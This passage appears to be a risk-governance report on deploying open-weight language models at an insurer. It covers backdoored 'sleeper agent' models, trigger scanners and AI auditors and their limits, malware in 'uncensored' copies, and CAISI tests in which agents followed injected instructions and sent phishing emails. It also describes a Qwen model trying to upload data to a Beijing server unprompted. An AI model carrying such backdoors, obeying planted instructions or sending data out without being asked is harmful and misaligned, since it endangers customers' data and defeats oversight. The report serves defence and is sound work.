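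Nobody has reported an organisation losing data or money to a backdoor of this kind. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron edits, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Kevin Kirkwood, CISO of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justifies preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). That seems a fair criticism of the phrase "sleeper agent", but the lack of reported cases offers less reassurance about how common such models are, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice.

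### How well can anyone detect a backdoor?

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 looks for three signs that its researchers had seen in backdoored models:

- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the request, and its answer becomes unusually predictable.
- The model tends to memorise the examples that someone used to plant the backdoor, and the right prompt can make it repeat parts of them, including the trigger.
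- An incomplete or misspelt trigger often works too. In some models a single token from it is enough.

The last two make the search far easier than guessing among 10¹⁵ sequences. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, scores fragments of that text against the three signs, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. The user doesn't need to know in advance what the backdoor does.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Many of the models that organisations now want to run are larger. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective and its false-positive rate low, but gives no figure for either.

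Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more trouble with a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways. Paxton-Fear's experiment fits that description fairly well. The researchers had not tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound. The scanner may also struggle with edited neurons, since an attacker who never trains the model on poisoned examples leaves few or none for the model to memorise.

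In November, Zeng and colleagues asked advanced AI agents to inspect the weights. They collected 114 altered models and 103 clean ones from public sources. Each agent received one model at a time and had up to two hours to examine and run it. The agents did not have the original for comparison or any hint about the trigger.

| AI auditor | Altered models caught | Altered models called clean | Clean models wrongly flagged | Clean models correctly cleared |
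|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases the auditor reached no decision. GPT-6 Astra was undecided about almost every clean model, so it could flag a model but never declare one clean. Opus 5.5 did declare models clean, but 47 of those had a backdoor. Still, when either auditor flagged a model in this test, it was usually right, and an organisation would have good reason to stop and investigate.

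The researchers also built an automatic detector from the patterns the AI agents had noticed and from their own knowledge of the attack. It caught 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models in the test, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 26%.

Even a 9.7% false positive rate would be a problem in practice, because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has one. Out of 10,000 models, the detector would catch about nine of the ten backdoored ones and also flag about 970 clean ones. A flagged model would have less than a 1% chance of being backdoored. Nobody knows the real proportion of backdoored models, but unless it is much higher, a flag from this detector justifies a closer look, not an accusation.

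Both sets of results are also limited because every altered model in the tests came from the same attack on the same three original models. Kirkwood pointed out that catching experimental modifications doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their detector needs testing on other kinds of edit.

Comparing a model with the original weights is more dependable. If a download is supposed to be an exact copy of an official release, any difference is reason to reject it, even if nobody knows what the difference does. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection means comparing a model with its unmodified original.

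The insurer's model is harder to check because it is supposed to differ from the original. Microsoft advises looking at the pattern of differences, since legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly and the neuron edits change a few by a lot. But someone who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning, as Paxton-Fear did, may well leave the same broad pattern as an honest developer, so the insurer would have to rely mostly on knowing who made the changes and why, and on limiting what the model can access. A digital signature can confirm who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, though it can't show that the publisher is honest.

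### Modified copies and lost safeguards

A modified copy can also be less safe than the original without anyone intending harm. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but this training is fairly easy to damage. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another, or compressing it to fit on cheaper hardware can weaken the model's refusals while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact, according to guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA reported by Help Net Security. Compression is routine when running a large model on a modest machine, so the insurer could end up with weaker safeguards just by picking the version that fits its server.

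Other people deliberately remove a model's refusals and advertise the result as "uncensored". Some users have good reasons to want such a model. For example, safety filters on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's July investigation.

The risk from losing a model's safeguards depends on who can talk to the model and what it can do. If ten trained claims handlers use it to summarise documents, its willingness to explain how to make a weapon is unlikely to affect the business, since a handler who wanted to misuse an AI model could find one at home. But if the insurer puts the same model on its website to answer customers, a stranger can coax it into abusive or dangerous answers and publish them under the insurer's name. A model that can send messages or change records also needs to resist harmful instructions in the documents it reads, and modification could plausibly weaken that resistance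 too.

So the insurer should test the exact copy it plans to use, because the original developer's published safety results are for a different set of weights.

"Uncensored" copies have also attracted ordinary criminals. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that a security researcher, Düzgün, scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five such models. Two of them, labelled as GGUF files, contained dormant malware when they appeared in mid-November 2026. On 26 November, an update to the template that formats conversations caused some AI applications to run it. The malware stole saved browser passwords, so these models were dangerous to load as well as to use.

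### Does it matter that many leading open-weight models are Chinese?

A model's Chinese origin matters a good deal if staff use a Chinese company's hosted service, and much less if the insurer runs the weights itself. Text typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to a Chinese company and is subject to Chinese law. Weights running on the insurer's own server can't send data anywhere by themselves, so text leaves only through the surrounding software or through tools the insurer has connected to the model.

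A test in October 2026 showed why those tools need limits. Cohere, a Canadian company that develops competing models, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model tried to upload a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing, even though its written reasoning had ruled out using external tools. The isolated test environment blocked the upload. Cohere then gave the model the start of a network command to complete, and some of the web addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China.

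The Indian Express's *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if many of those tasks involved saving files to Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour and had not measured how often it happens unprompted. Cohere's co-founder, Ivan Zhang, accepted that it is "really hard to assign intention".

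The training explanation seems more likely, since a spy would have little use for placeholder text. But the insurer can guard against either cause by blocking its server from connecting to unapproved addresses, which would make any upload to them fail. Without that block, a local model with the right tools could send out real claims data by accident.

Two tests of DeepSeek's models found weaknesses that would remain after a download. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published a study of code written by DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers used the open weights so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results, and they varied the background details in the coding tasks. With no politically sensitive details, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a location irrelevant to the programming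 task, the figure was 27.2%.

That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or nearly half in relative terms. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have unintentionally affected its code, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the effect. An insurer's claims work would rarely involve such political subjects, and the 19% is arguably more important for anyone planning to use AI-written code without review.

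The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. CAISI built agents on several models, gave them ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, and exposed them to malicious instructions. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running leading US models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on login details within the simulation. In a separate test using a common technique for getting around refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

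The finding about malicious instructions matters to the insurer because fraudsters can hide such instructions in claim forms. It shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, not that anyone sabotaged the model. CAISI also belongs to a government department that promotes American technology. Both studies are more than a year old, and newer Chinese models may do better or worse. The practical response is to run this kind of test on any model the insurer is considering, including an American one.

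F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, has raised broader concerns about Chinese open-weight models. Help Net Security quotes its researchers on undisclosed training data, the lack of any guarantee that nobody interfered with training, and the risk of fine-tuning for reasons outsiders can't see. These concerns justify caution but aren't evidence of tampering, and most of them apply to open-weight models from any country. F5 named Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and France's Mistral among the alternatives, and wrote that none of them are "without security limitations".

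Backdoor experiments support the same conclusion. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, altered five open-weight models so that they would insert malicious code into particular software projects, and found that the attack worked regardless of a model's design or origin. Microsoft's neuron edits worked on models from Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. For the insurer, the unknown person who modified its model is probably a bigger concern than the nationality of the company that first trained it.

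As of early December 2026, no deliberate backdoor has been publicly confirmed in a major developer's official release, whether Chinese, American or European. This is worth telling a committee, with the caution that current detection methods could miss one. A developer caught planting a backdoor would lose customers everywhere, and researchers give popular releases a lot of attention. But a state might accept that loss to reach a valuable enough target, so a defence contractor has more reason to worry than an insurer.

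A model's country of origin can still rule it out on legal grounds. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and banned the agencies from buying products or services that other companies had developed with DeepSeek's products. Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on the government's own computers. A company that sells to US agencies should get legal advice before it builds anything on DeepSeek's weights, even if its engineers are satisfied that no data would leave its systems.

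### How strong is the evidence for each risk?

In this table, "shown in a laboratory" means that researchers produced the behaviour in a test, with no known victim.

| Risk | Strength of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malware inside an "uncensored" copy | Seen in real attacks | Five models on Hugging Face; number of victims unknown |
| Backdoor in a modified copy that leaks credentials, runs commands or writes unsafe code | Shown in a laboratory | ProjectDiscovery, Paxton-Fear, Mada, Zeng and colleagues |
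| Modified copy that answers requests the original would refuse | Shown in a laboratory | Fogel and colleagues; free tools that strip safeguards |
| Agent that obeys malicious instructions in material it reads | Shown in a laboratory | CAISI's simulated tasks |
| Less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject | Shown in a laboratory | CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Local model with network tools that tries to upload data unprompted | Shown in a laboratory | One blocked attempt in Cohere's test; cause disputed |
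| Loss to an ordinary business from a backdoored copy | Plausible but unobserved | No confirmed case |
| Deliberate backdoor in a major developer's official release | Plausible but unobserved | No confirmed case |

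## Who should decide how much of this risk to accept?

The people who answer for the organisation's money and its customers should decide, using an estimate from technical staff. At a company like the insurer, that usually means a senior business manager for small risks, a risk committee for larger ones, and the board for the overall limit. If the security team approves or blocks the claims model on its own, it is trading a £300,000 saving against a possible loss to customers and shareholders without the authority to do so.

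### Appetite, tolerance, ownership and residual risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from a few standards. ISO 31000 is the international guideline on managing risk. COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a framework for managing all of a company's risks together. NIST publishes the Cybersecurity Framework and the IR 8286 series, which explains how to report cybersecurity risks alongside a company's other risks.

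Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. COSO's 2017 framework describes this as a judgement "on a broad level". ISO 31000 doesn't define the term, but it recommends that organisations specify the amount and type of risk they may take, relative to their objectives. An insurer has a large appetite for the risk of storms and car accidents, because customers pay it to take that risk, but it may have almost none for the risk of losing those customers' medical records.

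Risk tolerance is the measurable limit that applies the appetite to one kind of risk. COSO uses the term for how far performance may vary from a target, while ISO's risk vocabulary uses it for an organisation's readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment. Two directors can therefore agree on "the tolerance" and mean different things, so it is safer to write down a number and its unit.

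A risk owner is the named person who is accountable for a risk and has the authority to accept or reduce it. ISO 31000 pairs accountability with authority, but companies sometimes assign only accountability. If the insurer names the employee who installed the model as the owner, that person will take the blame for a leak but can't approve the money for a safer server.

A committee should consider the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls are in place. The insurer's model could expose every customer's claims history if it can read the whole database. Restricting it to the claim that a handler has open makes the residual risk much smaller and the committee's decision easier.

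Version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2024, added a function called Govern. Organisations that follow it set and maintain statements of their risk appetite and tolerance, and their leaders are responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk. The framework is voluntary for most companies, but a CISO can point to it when asking a reluctant board for a decision.

### Turning "low appetite" into a limit

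Suppose the insurer's policy is that it has "a low appetite for technology risk". The head of claims can argue that the model is low-risk, the CISO can argue that it isn't, and both positions are consistent with the policy.

NIST IR 8286A shows how to fix this with the example of a retailer. The retailer's appetite statement is that it must minimise disruption to its customer websites. The matching tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to two hours for no more than 5% of customers, so a manager who reads it knows what they can allow without asking anyone.

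The insurer's board could do the same by settling what counts as a loss, how large a loss worries it, over what period, and what probability is too high. For example, it might count all the costs of an incident, including investigation, compensation and lost business, and find that a loss above £5 million would force it to cancel other plans. Its limit could then be a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of losing over £5 million from one technology decision. Someone would still have to estimate whether the claims model falls within that limit, but everyone would be judging it against the same limit.

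Directors of an insurer should find this format familiar, because UK and EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but about the worst year in 200. The way of thinking is the same, but the two probabilities aren't comparable because the capital test covers the whole company.

The board sets a separate limit because it cares about how bad a single year could be as well as the average cost. A data scientist might object, correctly, that a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £5 million costs only £5,000 a year on average, far less than the £300,000 saving. But on averages alone, the project would look worthwhile even with a 1 in 20 chance of that loss, which costs an average of £250,000 a year.

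This limit doesn't cover smaller losses, so a project with a 1 in 10 chance of losing £4 million would pass. The board would probably want a second limit for such losses. The limit also applies to only one decision at a time. If the insurer makes 20 unrelated decisions that are each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one leads to a £5 million loss is about 2% a year. If several projects depend on the same software, one flaw could affect them all at once. For this reason, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, advises assessing risk in aggregate as well as model by model.

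An organisation that can't put a probability on its limit can use a scale such as red, amber and green, which NIST's playbook for managing AI risk also allows. This can work if somebody has written down what amber means in money, records or hours of disruption. Otherwise the head of claims and the CISO will argue about the colour instead of the probability.

### How a decision reaches the right person

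At the insurer, a data scientist in the claims team starts the process because they know what the model is for. They write down the task, the data it needs, the expected saving and the alternatives, including a hosted model. The security team checks the model, proposes controls, and estimates what could still go wrong and what that would cost. Both documents go to the head of claims, who is the natural risk owner because their budget gets the £300,000.

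The head of claims should accept the residual risk only if it is within the limits the board has delegated and would fall on the claims department alone. It may not fall there alone, because someone who steals logins from the model's server may get into the finance system, and the finance director has had no say in the project. The risk committee should decide whether to accept a risk that crosses departments like this. It can approve the project, ask for more controls, or refuse. The board sets the limits, and reviews an individual case only if the committee thinks they should change.

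Many large organisations divide these jobs using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line runs the business and manages its risks, so it includes the data scientist and the head of claims. The second line is made up of risk and compliance specialists, who advise the business and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which reports independently to the board on whether the first two lines are working.

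Security teams don't fit neatly into this scheme, because the same people often build the controls and judge whether they are good enough. The Federal Reserve guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for review by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get them fixed. A junior analyst who reviews their manager's firewall settings has the expertise but not the independence or standing. At the insurer, someone who didn't design the controls should review them before the estimate goes to the committee. Internal audit shouldn't do this review, because it would later have to audit its own work.

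### Why the security team should not accept the risk itself

The security team probably knows more about the model than anyone on the committee, so giving the decision to someone else requires a good reason. I think the strongest reason is that the team can see so little of the company.

A security team can estimate the risk of the claims model, but it can't compare that risk with the insurer's other risks. The committee may know that storm claims have used up most of this year's profit, or that a regulator is already examining how the company handles personal data. The same residual risk could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

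Whoever accepts the risk also needs the authority to do so. The money at stake belongs to shareholders and the records are about customers, and neither group has agreed to the project. Directors haven't asked them, but a director's role, unlike a security engineer's, includes legal duties to the company and accountability to its owners and regulators.

Technical staff bear some of the loss, although people also argue that they don't. A CISO may well lose their job after a serious breach but gets none of the £300,000 if the project succeeds, so refusing is safer for them. The data scientist who has spent weeks on the model has the opposite incentive. The Federal Reserve guidance warns about this kind of conflict between the people who develop a model and the people who validate it. The head of claims also has a stake, which is another reason to send the larger decisions to a committee.

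### What stays with technical staff

Only the people who made a risk estimate should be able to change it. If the security team puts the chance of a £5 million loss at 1 in 200, the head of claims shouldn't be able to change it to 1 in 2,000 before the committee meets, but can submit a second estimate with reasons. Technical staff also design the controls, and they need standing permission to disconnect a server during an attack.

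The security team should also refuse anything that law or company policy already forbids. If the model's licence bars commercial use, it can stop the project there. A committee can change company policy, but it can't accept a breach of the law as a business risk. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, for example, an organisation that finds it lacks the necessary security measures must correct this "without undue delay".

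A security team can use this power to refuse so broadly that it replaces the committee's decision. If the team bans all open-weight models, it has decided how much risk the company will take, so any policy that broad should require the committee's approval.

### What the law requires of directors

Most of the main European and US rules in force in December 2026 apply to locally hosted models, because they cover the systems a company uses, regardless of who built them. The exception is the US guidance on model risk in banks.

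NIS2 mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and banking. Article 20 requires the management body (usually the board) to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out (EUR-Lex, 2022). Its members must also take training so that they can identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them. They can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as personal accountability.

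The measures must protect the systems an organisation uses "for their operations" and cover how it acquires, develops and maintains them. That wording easily includes a model on the organisation's own server. But under Article 20, the board has to approve the measures, such as a policy for vetting models, not every download. Each EU country puts the directive into its own law, so the details of liability vary. The European Commission also proposed amendments in November 2025, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) has marked on the directive's text.

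EU insurers come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) rather than NIS2, which doesn't list insurance among its sectors. DORA has applied to most financial firms since 17 January 2025, according to SureCloud's *DORA Management Body Requirements*. Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for risks from information and communication technology, as the Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* explains. Firms must also set risk tolerance thresholds, according to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. That rule comes close to requiring the kind of limit the insurer's board has written.

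DORA's definition of technology risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 5 Governance and organisation* (2022), covers any reasonably identifiable circumstance in the use of a firm's systems that could compromise their security. Article 6, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *ICT risk management*, requires firms to protect their software, hardware and servers. A local model is therefore covered even if the firm downloaded it for free. DORA's detailed rules on contracts with technology suppliers probably help little with a model from a hub, because there is no contract, so the firm has to rely on its own controls.

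A purely British insurer is outside both EU laws. It answers to the UK's financial regulators, which have their own rules on operational resilience, and the Companies Act 2006 requires its directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Neither those rules nor the Act is specific to AI models, but a board that knowingly let a department connect an unchecked model to customer records might struggle to show that it had been diligent.

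Rules adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 require companies listed in the US to describe each year how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, how it learns about that risk, and what part management plays. eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* defines information systems to include those a company owns or uses, so local models count. Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. But they must describe their processes for managing the risk only if they have any, so the rule exposes weak oversight to investors without forbidding it.

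The SEC may narrow or withdraw these rules. Five financial trade associations asked it to do so in April 2026, arguing that the rules single out one risk for special treatment, according to the legal blog Freewritings. National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* lists cybersecurity among possible topics for a coming proposal to simplify disclosure, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of the wider rulebook.

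Board papers on AI in banking often cite SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. Guidance issued in April 2026 replaced it, and a footnote excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agents. The new guidance therefore doesn't cover a bank's use of an open-weight language model, though the same footnote calls for banks to apply their own governance to whatever is excluded. The guidance is also not enforceable, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

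The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, filled part of the gap in November with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers generative AI and agents, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. Examiners look at how AI changes the risks a bank already manages. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI. A source told Reuters in June that AI was already coming up in every bank examination, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

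### When staff download first

If every experiment has to wait for a committee that may meet four times a year, staff will stop asking for approval, because a capable employee can get a model running in an afternoon. Engineers will then in effect decide how much risk the company takes.

The best remedy is probably to let managers approve low-risk uses quickly, within limits the board has set. The OCC framework could help set those limits because it bases the strength of controls more on the consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the lowest of the framework's four tiers covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial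 data, while the highest covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether an action is reversible and where the system came from.

The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against its framework, but the insurer could borrow the idea:

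| Use of the model | Who can accept the residual risk |
|---|---|
| Isolated machine, public or invented data, no tools | Team leader |
| Internal documents without personal data, with staff checking every answer | Head of department, using the security team's estimate |
| Customer records, or the ability to change records or send messages | Risk committee |
| Any use that exceeds the board's limit | Nobody, unless the board changes the limit |

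The machine in the first row has to be properly isolated, because malware like the Open-OSS script does damage even if the experiment uses only invented data. The team leader should also add each model to a central inventory, as NIST's playbook recommends, so that the company can find every copy if a problem emerges later. DORA allows this kind of delegation as long as the board remains responsible for the limits and verifies that managers keep to them.

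Some models will already be in use when the committee first hears of them. The committee should ask whether it would approve such a model today, giving no credit for the work already done. The Federal Reserve guidance accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has finished validating it, and suggests telling those affected about its limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance doesn't cover language models, but this advice suits them well.

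### Organisations without a committee

A ten-person insurance broker has no risk committee and perhaps no security staff. The owner or managing director should decide, and has a stronger incentive to get it right than most committee members because the loss comes out of their own business. But the broker has no one to challenge the decision, especially if the owner also installed the model. An outside IT adviser could do that for a modest fee.

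Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* shows that management bodies bear overall responsibility for technology risk even at the smaller financial firms that qualify for DORA's simplified regime. A small firm with nobody to install updates may reasonably choose a hosted model.

### Blame and understanding

Risk acceptance can become a way to shift blame. A security team may want a signature mainly to protect itself, and a manager may sign because the project is late. After an incident, the security team points to the signature and the manager says nobody explained the risk.

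The security team should remain responsible for the quality of its estimate, and the risk owner for the decision and for paying for the agreed controls. An acceptance record with names and an expiry date makes these responsibilities harder to dispute later. The record won't help much if the manager had no realistic way to refuse, so the committee should occasionally check whether anyone ever refuses.

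The more serious objection is that committees may approve things they don't understand. NIS2's training requirement is a partial answer at best, since a director can attend a course and learn very little. Boards routinely approve decisions whose technical details they couldn't reproduce. An insurer's board, for example, relies on actuaries when it approves reserves for future claims. But actuaries have decades of claims data and belong to an established profession. Nobody has comparable data on backdoored models, so a committee depends much more on its advisers to be honest about what they don't know.

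Directors need to be able to explain, in their own words, what could happen to the company, roughly how likely it is, what it would cost, and what the company gains by taking the risk, but they don't need to understand pickle files. If they can't explain these things, the committee should postpone the decision and ask for a better explanation. It should also decide whether the model can run in the meantime, because if the model is already running, postponing the decision amounts to approving it until the next meeting.

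## Why do technical warnings often fail with boards and risk committees?

Many warnings fail because they describe a technical flaw without explaining what it means for the company. Directors usually can't check the technical claims, so they also judge the person making them, and may suspect that person has something to gain. The evidence for this comes mostly from interviews and small surveys about cybersecurity in general, not from tests of how boards respond to warnings about open-weight models.

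### What CISOs and senior managers said in interviews

*Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) reports on 21 interviews at 18 companies between October 2019 and July 2020. The interviewees were 15 CISOs, two chief executives, two finance chiefs, a chief information officer and a non-executive director. All the companies were listed on a major stock market, most were multinationals based in the UK, and none was an insurer.

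One of the researchers, a practising CISO, did all the interviews and found participants through professional contacts. This probably made other CISOs more candid, though it may have made managers more polite about CISOs. Only six participants came from outside security, so the study is better evidence of how CISOs see boards than of what boards think of them.

Both groups described the CISO as an interpreter. One CISO said that naming a "flavour of ransomware" means nothing to senior managers, so this CISO instead explained how exposed the company was, what an attack might cost and how much it would cost to reduce the risk. Another CISO compared the profession's language to hieroglyphics, and a finance chief complained of having to "unpick" reports full of acronyms.

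An interpreter also has a lot of influence over the decision. One CISO settled the company's risk tolerance by asking the board whether it wanted "good practice or best practice", and admitted that part of the job was "wordsmithing". A board that answers this question chooses a label without learning what could still go wrong under either option.

Directors mostly accepted that they had to rely on the CISO. The non-executive director said the board would never have deep expertise and needed to know which questions to ask. A CISO acknowledged that it is "very easy to mislead" a board that knows so little. One CISO said they relied partly on experience and gut feeling, and several CISOs were frustrated when managers pressed them for precise measurements.

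Fear came up throughout. Some CISOs used it deliberately, including one who ran simulated attacks for the executive committee and described watching its members panic. Another made sure to follow the frightening part with what the security team was doing about it. But one chief executive said that constant "shroud-waving" stops people taking the subject seriously. CISOs could also face anger for delivering bad news, and one CISO's chief executive had at one stage been "very angry" when presented with a risk.

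CISOs felt insecure in their jobs, and several expected to take the blame for a serious breach. Da Silva and Jensen argue that this insecurity encourages what they call "cyber sophistry", in which CISOs present threats in ways that protect their own position. An obscure and frightening threat makes the person who understands it harder to replace. The incentive is plausible, but the interviews don't show how often CISOs act on it. Some leaders also expected the CISO, the person most likely to be fired over the decision, to decide for them whether a risk was acceptable.

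*Cyber security and the Leviathan* (Da Silva, 2022), a companion paper, combines the same 21 interviews with the companies' annual reports. It interprets them using the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people obey a ruler in exchange for protection. Da Silva argues that a permanent sense of threat helps to justify security spending and intrusive controls, such as monitoring staff. Because the paper reuses the interviews, it doesn't independently confirm the first paper.

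The companion paper does show why advisers are still tempted to use fear. The chief executive who disliked shroud-waving also said that the more the company scared itself, the more inconvenience it would tolerate. A CISO recalled that boards "sat up and took notice" only when companies like British Airways and Marriott began to face massive fines over personal data. Fear seems to get attention when it is occasional and concerns something a director already worries about, such as a fine. The same chief executive wanted an adviser to say which threats to worry about and which to ignore.

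### What recent surveys add

Surveys since then suggest that CISOs now meet boards regularly but that the two still struggle to understand each other. The organisations behind most of these surveys seem to have paid for them themselves, and they sell services to CISOs or directors, so a communication gap is good for their business.

IANS Research's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) presents work by IANS, which sells advice to security leaders; Artico Search, a recruiter; and The CAP Group, which advises directors. It found that 95% of CISOs regularly update their boards, though they get only about 30 minutes. While 82% of directors were satisfied with what CISOs told them about regulation, only 47% were satisfied with how CISOs explained the impact of new threats. Only 30% of boards called their relationship with CISOs strong and collaborative.

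The survey included 17 directors, so 47% is eight people and 30% is about five. The CISO results are more reliable because they come from a separate survey of 663 CISOs. IANS Research's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026) also reports that only 15% of CISOs help shape strategy. A CISO in the other 85% may first hear about the insurer's claims model when someone asks for a security check.

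Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to technology executives, surveyed non-executive directors in spring 2025. Only 10% were strongly confident that their company's cybersecurity spending was worthwhile. Gartner's announcement describes the other 90% as lacking confidence, but some may have been fairly confident. Even so, a CISO who asks such a board for money to vet models probably starts with little goodwill.

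Two other studies rely more on interviews. Cambridge Judge Business School (2026), working with the cybersecurity company ISTARI, found that boards often concentrate on compliance or financial risk while CISOs deal with technical detail and disruption, which frustrates both. The company Pulse Security AI surveyed 42 people, interviewed more than 20 current and former CISOs, and ran workshops with about 22 security executives. SecureWorld's *The Board Meeting Is Working. Why the Governance Underneath It Isn't* (2026) reports that CISOs have learned to present on schedule and in the right vocabulary, but the governance behind the meetings is weaker. Pulse's participants were mostly security people, so this reflects the presenters' view of the meetings.

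### Five ways a warning can fail

Suppose the insurer's CISO writes that the claims model "contains pickle files and requires trust_remote_code". An engineer would understand this, but a director couldn't tell whether it was routine or an emergency. Familiar words can cause more trouble than jargon because nobody asks what they mean. At an insurer, "model" often means the formulas that actuaries use to set prices, so a director might approve a "local model" thinking the company's own staff had built it.

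The CISO could use plain English and still leave out the consequences. A paper might report ten flaws in llama.cpp, two of them rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The committee needs to know whether the insurer's server uses the memory-saving option that exposes it to those two and, if so, what an attacker could do to the business. The scores sound alarming but don't answer either question, and including the other eight flaws only makes the paper longer.

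Another paper might describe the Open-OSS malware in detail, from the fake OpenAI page to the stolen passwords, and end with a request to "note the risk". The directors leave worried but have nothing to approve, and the claims model keeps running. The same story will have less effect next quarter. Or the committee may ban all open-weight models because nobody can think of another action, and staff who still want to use one will stop mentioning it.

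Security papers also tend to leave out the benefits. If the CISO doesn't mention the expected £300,000 saving, or that claims records could stay on the insurer's own systems, the head of claims will. It will then look as if the CISO either didn't know about these benefits or left them out on purpose. Michael Isensee, a partner at KPMG, which sells security consulting, says that many companies still see the CISO as someone who blocks business, and that projects then go ahead without the CISO.

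At a security conference in Denver on 26 October 2026, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, recalled a board meeting at which a CISO struggled to explain how security related to the business (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The board began to question whether the CISO understood how the company made money, and became less confident in the CISO's ability to protect it. Weatherford concluded that CISOs need to know how their organisation earns its revenue as well as how to defend it.

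This is one person's recollection of an unnamed company, and Nvidia profits when businesses adopt AI. But the same thing could plausibly happen at the insurer. A director might ask how many claims the model would handle and what the team pays for its current system, and the CISO might not know. Neither answer would change the technical risk, but the director may well take the rest of the warning less seriously. Weatherford also said the CISO rarely owns the business risk of deploying AI and has to make sure leaders know who does.

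The last failure is to present a laboratory result as an incident. ProjectDiscovery's altered model leaked credentials only in the company's own test. If the CISO turns this into "hacked models are stealing companies' passwords", a director will reasonably ask which companies. The CISO will have no answer, since no organisation has reported such a loss from a backdoored model, and the director may start to doubt the Open-OSS attack too, which was real. A data scientist can make the opposite mistake by calling every risk theoretical because the backdoor research comes from laboratories. The case for separating laboratory results from incidents rests more on reasoning than on research into boards.

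### Technical staff hold mistaken beliefs too

Clearer communication won't help if the technical staff are wrong. Digregorio and colleagues, who found the flaws in Keras and Skops, also surveyed people who work with models. They didn't tell participants that the survey was about security, so that people would raise the subject only if it concerned them. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Most worked in AI, and nine were cybersecurity specialists.

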